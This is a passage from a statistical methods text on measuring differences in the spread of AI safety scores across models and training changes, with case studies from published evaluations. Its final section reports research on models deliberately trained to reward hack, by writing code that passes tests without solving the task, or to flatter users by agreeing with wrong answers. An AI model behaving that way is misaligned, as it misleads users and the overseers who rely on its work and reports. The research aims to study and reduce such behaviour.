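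It also makes the difference much harder to detect. With normal scores, the evaluator would need about 100 per group instead of 18.

Error that depends on the model or on the score can have almost any effect.

| Judge error | True variances | Observed variances | Observed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, variance 3 for both models | 4 and 1 | 7 and 4 | 1.75 |
| Independent, variance 3 for the first model only | 4 and 4 | 7 and 4 | 1.75 |
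| Independent, variance 3 for the second model only | 4 and 1 | 4 and 4 | 1 |
| Halves the first model's distances from its mean | 4 and 1 | 1 and 1 | 1 |

The true spreads differ in one of the first two rows and are equal in the other, but both rows have the same observed variances, so no variance test on the observed scores could distinguish them.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared judges with human labels on answers to adversarial prompts. Accuracy depended heavily on which model had written the answers, and many judges performed close to chance. Gautam and colleagues found that errors can also depend on severity. Their smallest judge gave a rating of low or passing to 44% of the cases that GPT-5 rated critical or high, compared with about 10% for their two largest local judges. A judge that misses severe failures removes the scores that contribute most to the variance.

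Errors in yes-or-no verdicts are never independent of the true label, because a judge can only mark a harmful answer too low and a harmless one too high. Suppose a judge flags a share s of harmful answers and a share f of harmless ones. The expected observed rate for a prompt with true harm rate p is then f + (s − f)p, so the variance of these expected rates across prompts is (s − f)² times the true variance. With s = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the judge reduces the variance by 36% instead of adding to it. If s and f are the same for both models, the ratio of the models' variances does not change. But if the judge flags 95% of one model's harmful answers and 75% of the other's, and 5% of the harmless answers from each, two models with equal spread will have a variance ratio of 0.81/0.49, or about 1.65.

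### Checks on the judge

The easiest check is to have the judge grade the same answers twice. If the errors in the two gradings are independent of each other and of the true score, the covariance between the gradings equals the true variance. In the example, the first model's scores would have a variance of 7 in each grading and a covariance of 4 between them, and the second model's would have 4 and 1. The ratio of the covariances is 4, which matches the ratio of the true variances. Analysts sometimes multiply the observed variance by the correlation between the gradings instead. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) points out that such corrections assume equal error variance in both measurements, an assumption the covariance does not require.

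Repeated grading cannot reveal mistakes that the judge makes every time. The judge that Latif and colleagues used almost always repeated its verdicts, yet Zhang moved a harm rate by 24 points by changing a judge's instructions. An evaluator should therefore also vary the judge and the wording, using the same combinations for both models. *Hidden Measurement Error* estimates that using three judges with three wordings each would reduce the standard error of the mean by 49%, but would take nine times as many gradings. Using five wordings and eight repetitions would reduce it by only another 5% and take 120 times as many gradings as the original single grading.

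The correlation between two sets of scores does not show whether their spread differs. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) tested a reworded judge prompt by correlating the new scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, with the original ones. If the new wording had halved every score, the correlation would still have been 1, but the variance would have fallen by three quarters.

The percentage of matching verdicts can also be misleading. If two judges each label 99% of answers safe at random, they will agree about 98% of the time. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had six judges grade the same answers in six languages. On answers about topics such as financial advice, one judge's safety verdicts matched across languages 98.67% of the time, but their Krippendorff's alpha was only 0.09, on a scale where 1 is perfect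 agreement and 0 is agreement no better than chance. The researchers caution that alpha can be unduly low when nearly all labels are the same, so evaluators should report both figures.

Some disagreements between judges come from different definitions of safety rather than from errors. In the same study, Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the advice unsafe on the grounds that it was inappropriate for a language model to give, while the other judges mostly accepted it. Averaging their scores would combine the two definitions, so the evaluator has to choose one first.

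Only human labels can reveal mistakes that all the judges share. The evaluator needs them for a random sample of answers from each model, with enough harmful answers to estimate s and f separately. With graded scores, the evaluator can also use the labels to check whether the error depends on severity. *Characterizing Measurement Error in the German Socio-Economic Panel* (2025) uses administrative records in the same way for survey data, to calculate how strongly the errors correlate with the true values. Human labels are less reliable than such records, so at least two people should label some of the same answers.

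Labels from an earlier test may not be enough to choose and recalibrate an instruction for a new one. Weng and colleagues used labels from one collection to choose and recalibrate a single instruction, and separately to recalibrate the average of all 15 instructions. The single instruction gave better probabilities than the average for all seven models on new examples from that collection, but the average did better for six of the seven on the other collection.

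## Evidence from comparisons of many models

Comparisons of released models use the same prompts and judge for every model. They are common because an evaluator needs only access to the models. But released models differ in size, training data, safety training and default settings at once, so nobody can attribute a difference in spread to any one of these. Each model also usually comes from a single training run, so part of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs of the same method.

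### Twenty models in ten domains

Contreras (2025), in *Policy-Grounded Safety Evaluation of 20 Large Language Models*, tested 20 commercial models in ten risk domains, such as misinformation, self-harm and impersonation. Each model answered 226 prompts once each, with 20 to 25 prompts per domain. A model's score in a domain is the percentage of its answers that were safe, and the standard deviation describes how much its ten domain scores vary.

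Contreras works for Aymara, the startup whose product generated the prompts and scored the answers. The company therefore has an interest in results that show a need for such testing, and it has not released the full set of prompts. One human rater labeled 226 of the answers without seeing the automatic labels, and the two sets of labels matched for 93% of them.

| | Claude Haiku 3.5 (safest) | Command R (least safe) |
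|---|---|---|
| Mean over ten domains | 86.2% | 52.4% |
| Standard deviation over domains | 21.1 | 30.2 |
| Largest standard deviation possible at that mean | 34.5 | 49.9 |
| Observed as a share of the largest possible | 61% | 60% |

The less safe model's variance is 2.05 times the other's, but the difference is not statistically significant (p = 0.30). With nine degrees of freedom for each model, an F test at the 5% level requires a ratio of about 4.03. The last row of the table suggests that there may be no difference to detect, because the two models are equally variable relative to how much variation each mean allows.

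This F test is only an illustration, because it assumes independent, normally distributed scores and a pair of models chosen beforehand. These scores have fixed limits and come from the same ten domains, and the two models are the extremes of a ranking. None of the 190 possible pairs among the 20 models reaches 4.03, because the largest standard deviation is 34.1 and the smallest is 18.8, a variance ratio of 3.3.

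Bartlett's test on all 20 standard deviations gives a statistic of 6.4, whereas chance alone would produce about 19 on average. If the scores were independent and normal, a value this low would occur less than 1% of the time. The standard deviations are probably this similar because the models were scored on the same domains, and nearly all of them did well on misinformation and badly on impersonation.

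By a rough calculation from the published figures, differences between domains account for 64% of the variation in the 200 domain scores, and differences between models account for 15%. The remaining 21% comes from models that did unusually well or badly in particular domains. For an average model, about three quarters of the variance across domains comes from a pattern that all the models share. A model's standard deviation in this evaluation therefore mostly measures how much the domains differ in difficulty.

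The shared pattern also hides differences between the models' means. Contreras found a barely significant difference between models (F = 1.68, p = 0.04) and no significant difference between any two of them, and attributed this to the small number of domains. But that analysis treats differences between domains as noise. Removing those differences raises F to about 6.5, which is very strong evidence that the models' means differ.

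The evaluation also gives the spread over models within each domain, which is a different unit of variation.

| Domain | Mean | Standard deviation over 20 models | Largest possible at that mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 95.7% | 6.7 | 20.3 |
| Sexually explicit content | 60.0% | 24.9 | 49.0 |
| Unqualified professional advice | 53.8% | 19.5 | 49.9 |
| Privacy and impersonation | 24.3% | 11.4 | 42.9 |

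The models' scores differ far more on explicit content than on misinformation, but the limits of the scale make some of that gap unavoidable. Even if the misinformation scores had been as spread out as their mean allows, their standard deviation would have been smaller than the 24.9 for explicit content. The privacy scores are more informative because their mean allows a wide spread, yet the models scored alike. With 22 prompts, sampling noise alone could produce a standard deviation of up to 9 points in the privacy scores, so the models may hardly differ in how often they fail on privacy.

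### Attackers and targets

In *Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment*, Nathanson, Matuszek and Williams (2026) had language models try to talk one another into harmful answers. The same 11 models served as attackers and as targets. Each attempt used one of 30 harmful requests and lasted at most five turns. Three judge models graded the target's answers from 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful. The researchers averaged the three grades, then averaged the resulting scores over the requests for each pair of attacker and target.

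The variance of mean harm was 0.180 on the attacking side and 0.097 on the target side. The natural reading is that the average harm a model obtained as an attacker varied more across models than the average harm it produced as a target. However, the paper does not give the formula. If the researchers instead computed a variance over targets for each attacker and then averaged those variances, the larger number would mean that the targets differed more.

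The paper reports no test of the difference between the variances. If each variance comes from 11 averages, as seems most likely, an F test gives a ratio of 1.86 and p = 0.34. This test ignores that the same models fill both roles. Both variances are also calculated from averages over many conversations, so they don't measure how consistently any one model attacks or resists.

### Identical medians in a clinical test

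Medical researchers often compare chatbots by asking each one the same patient questions and having doctors grade the answers. In *Risk-centered benchmarking of large language models for AI-enabled counseling*, Fei, Xie and colleagues (2026) put 35 questions about thyroid eye disease to five chatbots in December 2025. Two eye specialists graded each answer's safety from 1 to 5 (safest) without knowing which chatbot had written it.

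All five chatbots had a median safety grade of 4, and both quartiles were also 4. The full counts are less uniform.

| Chatbot | Grade 2 | Grade 3 | Grade 4 | Grade 5 | Grades of 3 or below | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0 | 2 | 30 | 3 | 2 | 0.15 |
| ChatGPT-5.2 | 0 | 7 | 23 | 5 | 7 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0 | 6 | 25 | 4 | 6 | 0.29 |
| Doubao | 1 | 6 | 23 | 5 | 7 | 0.43 |
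| Qwen3-Max | 1 | 3 | 25 | 6 | 4 | 0.38 |

The interquartile range is zero for every chatbot because it leaves out the lowest and highest quarters of the grades. Eight of a chatbot's 35 answers could have received the worst possible grade without changing its lower quartile, even though such answers matter most in a safety evaluation.

Fei and colleagues found no significant difference in safety (p = 0.905), but their Friedman test checks only whether some chatbots tend to rank higher than others, not whether their scores differ in spread. A Brown–Forsythe test on the counts does not establish a difference in spread either (F = 1.21, p = 0.31). This test ignores that all the chatbots answered the same questions, because the counts do not show which grades are for the same question.

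Gemini and Doubao differ most in variance, with a ratio of 3.0. An ordinary F test gives p = 0.002 for this pair, while the Brown–Forsythe test gives p = 0.04. Neither p-value is corrected for picking the most different of ten pairs. Gemini received two low grades, while ChatGPT and Doubao received seven each. An exact test comparing Gemini with either of them gives p = 0.15. Gemini's answers may well be more uniform, but 35 questions with one answer each are too few to be confident of that. Fei and colleagues warn that their result does not show that the chatbots are equally safe, and that single answers cannot measure how much a chatbot varies on one question.

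### A test on the variance of repeated answers

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Deficiencies in clinical reasoning of LLMs in low back pain management*, collected repeated answers and tested whether the spread of those answers differed. Five models answered 30 clinical questions about back pain three times each, in separate sessions. Three specialists graded the answers from 1 to 5 on safety and four other qualities. Of the comparisons in this section, this is the closest to a formal test of spread in safety scores, but it was a secondary analysis in a study mainly about averages and types of error.

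For each model and question, the researchers calculated the variance of the scores from the three answers. They then compared every pair of models with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences between the two models' variances on each question by size and checks whether the positive or the negative differences have the larger ranks. The test suits this design because it compares models on the same questions and does not require normally distributed scores.

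The study reports GPT-4o as significantly more stable on safety. Several features of the analysis make that result hard to assess:

- The published table appears to give average ranks instead of variances. The five values for each quality add up to about 15, as the ranks 1 to 5 do. GPT-4o's value for safety is 2.61 and the highest, for o3, is 3.17, but readers cannot tell whether the underlying variances differ by 5% or by a factor of five.
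- With 30 questions, every average rank would be a multiple of 1/60, and 2.61 is not. The values are compatible with 90 sets of ranks, one for each question and specialist. In that case the test may have counted three people's grades of the same answers as independent evidence.
- The text says that GPT-4o also had significantly lower variance on practicality, but in the table it shares the highest average rank for that quality.
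- GPT-4o had the highest average safety grade (4.59, compared with 4.46 for o3). A mean that close to the top of the scale leaves about a fifth less room for variance.

The specialists' agreement was also only moderate (an intraclass correlation of 0.62, where 1 is perfect), so judge error may have made some models seem less stable than others.

GPT-4o may still have given steadier safety advice, and other evaluators could copy the method. They would need to publish the actual variances, use one value per question, and check whether the difference in variance is larger than expected from the means.

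### Levene's test as a preliminary check

More often, medical evaluations use variance tests only to decide how to compare means. *Comparative performance of large language models for patient-initiated ophthalmology consultations* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists Levene's test as a check before choosing between analysis of variance and a rank test, but reports no result for it. The spread of its safety grades may have differed between models, since the quartiles were 4 and 4 for ChatGPT-4o and 2 and 3 for Doubao.

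Geantă, Bădescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Emerging Role of Large Language Models in Improving Prostate Cancer Literacy*, ran three variance tests (Levene, Bartlett and Fligner–Killeen) on experts' ratings of three chatbots and a printed patient guide. The ratings covered accuracy, timeliness, completeness and ease of use, but not safety. None of the tests was significant, and the researchers concluded that the assumption of equal variances held. But each source had only eight total scores, one from each expert. That is enough to detect a threefold difference in standard deviation, but not enough to detect a twofold one reliably. The same experts also rated all four sources, so the scores were not independent.

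Analysts run the preliminary check because ordinary analysis of variance can give too many or too few false positives when the groups have unequal variances. Gastwirth and colleagues simulated two alternatives with normally distributed scores in three groups. One was Welch's test, which allows for unequal variances. The other was the two-step practice, which uses a Levene-type test to choose between the ordinary test and Welch's.

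| Group sizes | Ratio of standard deviations | Ordinary test | Welch's test | Two-step practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1 : 1 : 1 | 4.8% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| 10, 10, 10 | 1 : 3 : 5 | 6.7% | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| 20, 10, 10 | 1 : 3 : 5 | 14.0% | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| 10, 10, 20 | 1 : 3 : 5 | 2.3% | 5.3% | 5.3% |

The percentages are false-positive rates, which should be 5%. The ordinary test's rate is far from 5% only when the groups differ in both size and spread. Chatbot comparisons usually have groups of equal size, since every model answers the same questions, so the problem that the preliminary check addresses is small there.

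Welch's test avoids the problem without a preliminary step. It had about 2 to 3% less power than the two-step practice when the variances were equal, and about 2 to 3% more when they were not. Gastwirth and colleagues therefore recommend it for general use. They accept the two-step practice in fields that are used to it, provided the preliminary test uses a significance level of 15% to 25%. At the usual 5%, the preliminary test would too often miss unequal variances, and the researcher would then use the wrong test. They also cite a more general concern, that the second test's properties depend on the result of the first.

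Their simulations used independent groups, so Welch's test is not the right choice either for models that answered the same questions, whose scores need a paired or mixed analysis. Researchers who treat unequal spread as an obstacle to comparing means will also usually not report how large it was or which model varied most, and no choice of significance level can recover that information. Medical evaluations have probably produced many variance tests on chatbot scores whose results nobody can now use.

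### Modelling the mean and the spread together

Location–scale regression estimates differences in mean and spread at the same time, and can allow for the prompts that the models share. Jeanselme, Palma and Barrett (2025), in *Assessing the impact of variance heterogeneity and misspecification in mixed-effects location-scale models*, describe it for patients whom doctors measure repeatedly. For safety scores, prompts can take the place of patients. Let yᵢⱼₖ be the score of the k-th answer that model j gives to prompt i. The equation for the mean is

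yᵢⱼₖ = μ + aⱼ + uᵢ + εᵢⱼₖ,

where μ is the overall average, aⱼ is the effect of the model, uᵢ is the effect of the prompt, and εᵢⱼₖ is a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σᵢⱼ. An ordinary regression would assume the same σ everywhere. Location–scale regression gives it an equation of its own:

ln σᵢⱼ = γ + dⱼ + vᵢ.

Here γ sets the overall level of spread, dⱼ is the model's effect on it, and vᵢ is the prompt's effect. The logarithm keeps σ positive. If one model's dⱼ is 0.69 higher than another's, its standard deviation is again about twice as large, on every prompt. Testing whether all the dⱼ are equal tests for equal spread while allowing for differences in the means and in the prompts.

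The prompt effects uᵢ and vᵢ come from normal distributions and may be correlated, for example if prompts with low average harm also vary little because their scores are near the bottom of the scale. Luo and colleagues computed a separate variance for each prompt, but a variance from three answers is very imprecise, so pooling the prompts has an advantage. Jeanselme and colleagues cite earlier work showing the same weakness in standard deviations calculated separately for each patient.

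What σ measures depends on the data. In the Aymara evaluation, domains could replace prompts, and uᵢ would absorb the difficulty that all the models share. σ would measure how far a model departs from the usual pattern across domains, not how uneven its own safety is. If each model answers each prompt only once, σ combines random variation in word choice with variation from the model being unusually good or bad on particular prompts.

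A mistake in the equation for the mean can produce a false difference in spread. Jeanselme and colleagues simulated patients whose average outcome and variability both depended on age. When they left age out of the equation for the mean, the estimates of spread were biased, even though the equation for spread was correct. Leaving age out of the equation for spread made the estimated effect on the mean less precise but did not bias it.

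Any variation that the mean equation doesn't explain ends up in the error. If the omitted part is independent of the true error, its variance adds to the error variance. Suppose 20 models all have an error standard deviation of 10 points, and half of the prompts set the request in a fictional story. The story raises one model's expected harm score by 20 points but does not affect the others. If the mean equation has no term for this effect, the model's scores will be about 9.5 points above the equation's predictions on the story prompts and 9.5 below on the rest, after the shared prompt effects have absorbed a little of the difference. Its apparent variance is then 100 + 90 = 190, and its standard deviation is 13.8 instead of 10. An evaluator would report that the model is erratic, when it is actually predictable and has one specific weakness.

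Some errors in the mean equation do not have this effect. When the true effect of age on the mean followed a sine curve but the fitted equation used a straight line, the estimated effect of age on spread hardly changed. Jeanselme and colleagues conclude that leaving out a relevant variable is worse than giving it the wrong shape. They also warn that any conclusion about spread holds only for the mean equation used to reach it, so an evaluator should check whether the estimates of dⱼ stay similar under reasonable changes to that equation.

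The simulated outcomes were all normally distributed, but safety scores near the floor are not. Related software supports other distributions and allows a separate equation for each parameter. For counts of harmful answers, analysts could use the beta-binomial model and let both the mean harm rate and the overdispersion ρ depend on the AI model.

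## Evidence from comparisons before and after an intervention

A difference in spread has fewer possible explanations when it is between versions of one model before and after a training change than when it is between unrelated models. The evaluator can use the same prompts and judge for both versions, and a developer can sometimes keep the rest of the training the same.

### The shift function

An evaluator can check whether training caused a location shift by calculating a shift function, which subtracts matching quantiles. If Q(q) is the q quantile of the scores, then

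Δ(q) = Q_after(q) − Q_before(q).

If there are as many scores before the intervention as after it, the evaluator sorts each set and finds the difference between the two scores at each rank. The table shows ten invented harm scores on a scale from 0 to 100 and three possible results of training, with the changes in brackets.

| Before | Uniform fall | Narrowing | Worse tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 (−10) | 20 (0) | 8 (−12) |
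| 25 | 15 (−10) | 23 (−2) | 13 (−12) |
| 30 | 20 (−10) | 26 (−4) | 18 (−12) |
| 35 | 25 (−10) | 29 (−6) | 23 (−12) |
| 40 | 30 (−10) | 32 (−8) | 28 (−12) |
| 45 | 35 (−10) | 35 (−10) | 33 (−12) |
| 50 | 40 (−10) | 38 (−12) | 38 (−12) |
| 55 | 45 (−10) | 41 (−14) | 43 (−12) |
| 60 | 50 (−10) | 44 (−16) | 48 (−12) |
| 90 | 80 (−10) | 62 (−28) | 98 (+8) |
| **Mean:** 45 | 35 | 35 | 35 |
| **Standard deviation:** 19.4 | 19.4 | 11.6 | 24.3 |
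| **Average of the worst 5%:** 90 | 80 | 62 | 98 |

The mean falls by 10 points in all three cases, but plotting the changes against the old scores tells them apart. The uniform fall gives a flat line, which indicates a location shift. The narrowing gives a straight sloping line, because each score's distance from the mean shrinks to 60% of its old value. The worse tail gives a line that is flat for nine scores and bends upwards at the end.

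The last row shows expected shortfall, a measure from finance that averages all quantiles above 0.95. It is more informative than the 0.95 quantile alone, which does not change when the scores above it get worse. With ten scores, the worst 5% is half a score, so the highest score determines the result. With 400 prompts, it would be the average of the 20 highest scores.

Scores on individual prompts can get worse even when the shift function is flat, as in the earlier example with four prompts, because the function compares distributions. A floor can also produce a slope, since scores of zero cannot fall. The estimates are least certain at the extreme quantiles, which depend on few scores. The evaluator can measure this uncertainty with a bootstrap that keeps each prompt's before and after scores together.

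If a judge uses only a few grades, many quantiles have the same value and the shift function moves in jumps. Comparing the share of answers at or above each grade is then clearer, and closer to what most of the available studies report.

### Safe completions and the severity of harm

OpenAI used to train its models to either comply with a risky request or refuse it, depending on what the user seemed to intend. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which o3, a model trained this way, fully answered a neutrally worded question about igniting fireworks but refused a blunter request for the same details.

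Their alternative, which OpenAI used for GPT-5, scores each answer for safety (s) and helpfulness (h), both from 0 to 1, and rewards the model with h × s. A borderline violation lowers s slightly, while a severe one reduces the reward to zero. This should encourage partial answers between the extremes of a harm scale, which would reduce the variance at any given mean.

For a controlled comparison, the researchers trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that were meant to differ only in their safety training. They also compared two production models, o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in architecture, training data and general ability. Both comparisons used about 9,000 prompts from real ChatGPT conversations, with four answers to each. A model sorted the prompts by the user's apparent intent into benign, dual-use (possibly legitimate but open to misuse) and malicious.

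GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than o3 for every type of intent, with gains of 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones. In the controlled comparison, safe-completion training improved safety on dual-use prompts and left it about the same on the others. The effects differed by type of prompt, although benign prompts probably had less room to improve.

A judge model also graded the severity of each unsafe answer as negligible, low, moderate or high. Safe-completion training moved unsafe answers from the upper two grades towards the lower two in both comparisons and for all three types of intent. High-severity answers decreased most on malicious prompts. The largest published difference was on a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risks, where 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers were graded moderate or high, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's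 (11.0% moderate and 3.7% high).

These percentages are shares of the unsafe answers only, and the training also changes which answers are unsafe. The severe share of all answers equals the unsafe share of all answers multiplied by the severe share of unsafe answers. The severe share of all answers and the severe share of unsafe answers can therefore move in different directions, as these invented figures show.

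| Per 1,000 answers | Before | Training removes only mild failures | Training adds many mild failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers | 100 | 50 | 200 |
| Severe answers | 40 | 40 | 50 |
| Severe share of unsafe answers | 40% | 80% | 25% |
| Severe share of all answers | 4% | 4% | 5% |

In the last column, the average failure is milder, but users receive severe answers more often than before. This possibility matters for malicious requests about illegal activity, where the controlled safe-completion model failed slightly more often than the refusal model. Yuan and colleagues argue that the additional failures were probably mild. They also report severity as a share of all answers, and by that measure too, severe grades became less common relative to milder ones. For the biological prompts, GPT-5 Thinking gave fewer unsafe answers and a smaller share of those were severe, so moderate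 and severe answers must have fallen by at least 66% as a share of all answers.

### A probable change in variance that nobody tested

Yuan and colleagues also asked people to rate answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity, from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe). Three to five reviewers compared each pair of answers without knowing which model wrote each one.

| | Controlled: refusal | Controlled: safe completion | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
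|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share rated 2 or 3 | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Mean rating | 2.513 | 2.573 | 2.461 | 2.589 |
| Standard error of the mean | 0.0090 | 0.0082 | 0.0113 | 0.0095 |
| Largest standard deviation possible at that mean | 1.11 | 1.05 | 1.15 | 1.03 |

The worst failures decreased by a larger proportion than failures in general. The share of ratings at the bottom of the scale fell by 33% in the controlled comparison and 50% in the production one, while the combined share of 0s and 1s fell by about 23% and 33%.

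The standard errors also reflect spread, because a standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of ratings. Reviewers rated both answers in every pair, so the two sets of answers should have the same number of ratings. If they do, the standard deviation was about 9% lower with safe completions in the controlled comparison and about 16% lower in the production comparison.

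These differences are probably too large to be due to chance. With a kurtosis of about 5, and counting only one independent rating per prompt, the 9% fall is about three standard errors from zero and the 16% fall is more than five. Part of each fall is due to the ceiling of the scale, since the higher means lowered the largest possible standard deviation by 5% and 10% respectively. Reviewers may also have agreed more often about the new models' answers. The data therefore suggest unequal effects and unequal variances, with a modest change in spread beyond what the higher means would imply.

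OpenAI ran this study on its own models and reports only one pair of models in each comparison. The change in spread is across answers and reviewers, so the data cannot show whether safe-completion training gives more consistent results across repeated training runs.

### Toxicity before and after instruction tuning

*The effect of fine-tuning on language model toxicity* (Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2024) compares four small open models before and after their developers trained them to follow instructions. The prompts included 1,000 selected for severe toxicity and 1,000 drawn at random from the same collection. A classifier scored each answer from 0 to 1, and the toxicity rate is the share of answers that scored above 0.5.

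| Model | Severe prompts, before and after | Relative change | Random prompts, before and after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 15.2% and 7.8% | −49% | 2.2% and 2.8% | +27% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 14.0% and 7.2% | −49% | 2.1% and 1.0% | −52% |
| Gemma-2B | 8.7% and 1.5% | −83% | 1.3% and 0.5% | −62% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10.4% and 1.1% | −89% | 1.5% and 0.2% | −87% |

In percentage points, the training had a much larger effect on the severe prompts for every model, so it did not shift all prompts equally. For Llama-3.1 and Gemma-2-2B, however, the proportional reductions were almost the same for both sets, so on a log scale those results are close to a location shift. Llama-2 does not fit this pattern, because its overall toxicity rate fell from 9.2% to 6.3% while its rate on 100 prompts about gender rose from 7% to 15%. That rise could be due to chance (p is about 0.07), especially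 since it is one of many comparisons.

Hawkins and colleagues then fine-tuned the instruction-tuned models on Dolly, a general dataset that Fraser and colleagues also used, and the Gemma models lost most of their improvement. Gemma-2B's toxicity rate rose from 1.5% to 14.6% on severe prompts and from 0.5% to 3.7% on random ones. Fraser and colleagues found that the variance of toxicity scores rose after similar fine-tuning of Mistral.

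Hawkins and colleagues could also have compared spread. They fitted a t-distribution to each model's toxicity scores, estimating both its mean and its scale parameter σ, but reported only the differences in means. Estimates of σ might not have helped much, because a t-distribution poorly describes scores that are mostly near 0 with a few near 1. σ would mainly describe how tightly the harmless answers cluster, and the toxic answers would have little influence on it.

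### Less varied answers and less varied harm

Safety and instruction training can also make a model's answers to the same question more alike. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, asked base models and their instruction-tuned versions the same questions ten times each and grouped similar answers into clusters. For Qwen3-14B, all ten answers fell into one cluster on 1.0% of 200 questions with the base version and 28.5% with the tuned version. Answer diversity fell by a factor of 2.6, and a Wilcoxon test gave p < 10⁻⁶.

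The size of the effect depends on the model and on the clustering method. All answers to a question fell into a single cluster for only 5.5% of questions with a tuned Llama model, 1.0% with a tuned Mistral model and 0.5% with Tulu-3, another model based on Llama. On a larger set of 790 questions, a tuned model's answers formed a single cluster for 40% of questions when Liu grouped answers by shared word pairs, and for 79% when he grouped them by a numerical representation of their meaning.

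Liu also tested one model after each stage of training. The single-cluster rate was 0% for the base model, 1.5% after supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers) and 4.0% after direct preference optimisation (training to favour the better of two answers). He attributes the loss of diversity to the preference training. But Tulu-3 also had preference training and showed only a small rise, which suggests that the effect depends on the details of the training.

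This is a formal comparison of spread before and after training, but it measures the spread of answers, and the questions test truthfulness. The variance of harm scores could change in either direction when answers become less varied:

- A base model might give ten different harmless answers to a prompt, while the tuned model alternates between one standard refusal and one harmful answer. The number of clusters falls from ten to two, but the variance of yes-or-no harm scores rises from 0 to 0.25.
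- A base model might give a harmful answer 30% of the time on every prompt. If the tuned model settles on one answer per prompt, and that answer is harmful on 30% of prompts, the variance of 0.21 moves from within prompts to between them. The total stays the same, and the model has changed from the pattern of Model A to that of Model B.
- If the tuned model settles on a harmless answer to every prompt, both parts of the variance fall to zero.

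Counts of clusters cannot distinguish these cases, so an evaluator needs to score the repeated answers for harm. Liu's data show that the effects on diversity differ across models, but provide no evidence about the variance of harm.

### Consistency training

Consistency training makes agreement an explicit goal by training a model to give similar answers when someone rewords a prompt or asks it again. If the model's usual behaviour is harmful, more consistency could make it reliably harmful. Africa and Mani (2026), in *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, tested this at the UK AI Security Institute with models that they had deliberately trained to misbehave in one of four ways:

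- Reward hacking, such as writing code that passes a test without solving the task.
- Emergent misalignment, broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as risky financial advice.
- Spurious correlation, where a model relies on a misleading clue in its training data.
- Sycophancy, here agreeing with a user's wrong answer to a maths problem.

They then applied seven consistency methods. Five fine-tune the model on its own answers after it has selected, checked, revised or graded them. The other two train the model to treat a prompt with a misleading cue as it would treat the same prompt without the cue, BCT by matching the model's answers and ACT by matching its internal activations. The table gives the number of runs in which the misbehaviour became less frequent.

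| Method | Reward hacking | Emergent misalignment | Spurious correlation | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Confidence | 11 of 27 | 11 of 22 | 9 of 27 | 4 of 27 |
| Diverse-Decoding | 20 of 27 | 10 of 23 | 16 of 25 | 11 of 26 |
| Multi-View | 11 of 27 | 16 of 21 | 10 of 27 | 6 of 27 |
| Self-Refinement | 20 of 27 | 21 of 27 | 14 of 27 | 6 of 27 |
| Self-Rewarding | 10 of 27 | 19 of 27 | 17 of 27 | 7 of 27 |
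| ACT | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 2 of 20 |
| BCT | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| All methods | 111 of 175 | 115 of 160 | 86 of 173 | 43 of 174 |

Consistency training usually reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment, but usually failed to reduce sycophancy. Africa and Mani describe the 131 runs in which sycophancy did not fall as getting worse, but that count includes any runs in which it did not change. Some models were probably sycophantic almost every time before training (the average rate was 77.6%) and could hardly get worse. Average sycophancy still increased under six of the seven methods.

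The effects also depended strongly on the model. Across the five methods that fine-tune a model on its own answers, sycophancy rose by an average of 19.8 points for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B but fell by 0.2 points for the instruction-tuned version. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama models, reward hacking rose by an average of 23 points and did not decrease in any of ten runs, whereas it usually decreased in smaller models.

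The published figures establish a change in spread in one case. With Diverse-Decoding, the change in the reward-hacking rate had a mean of −27.7 points and a standard deviation of 28.6. Before consistency training, the rates had a standard deviation of 12.9 points. Since each new rate is the old rate plus the change, the standard deviation afterwards must be at least 28.6 − 12.9 = 15.7 points, whatever the correlation between the old rate and the change. This is more than 12.9, so the rates became more spread out across runs, assuming that the runs with this method started with about the same spread as the rest. This is a case of both unequal effects and unequal variances. The runs used different models as well as different seeds, so the increase does not show that repeated training of one model became less predictable.

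For ACT and emergent misalignment, the spread fell instead, because rates cannot go below 0%. Before training, the average rate was 18.0%, with a standard deviation of 19.0 points, and ACT reduced the rate by 17.2 points on average. If the starting figures apply to the ACT runs, the average afterwards was about 0.8%. The largest possible standard deviation at that mean is 8.9 points, so the spread must have fallen by more than half.

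That improvement may also have come with a large loss of general ability. Models trained with ACT and BCT averaged 28% and 26% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge on which guessing gives 25%, while models trained with the other methods averaged between 52% and 53%. A model that has lost most of its abilities may misbehave less simply because it can no longer do much.

### Did the misalignment scores shift evenly?

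Africa and Mani also looked at the distribution of scores for emergent misalignment. A judge had scored each answer from 0 to 100, and Africa and Mani had counted answers below 30 as misaligned. To check whether this cutoff mattered, they recalculated the results of 75 runs with five different cutoffs.

| Cutoff | Average change in the share of answers below it |
|---|---|
| 20 | −1.6 points |
| 25 or 30 | −4.3 points |
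| 35 or 40 | −6.7 points |

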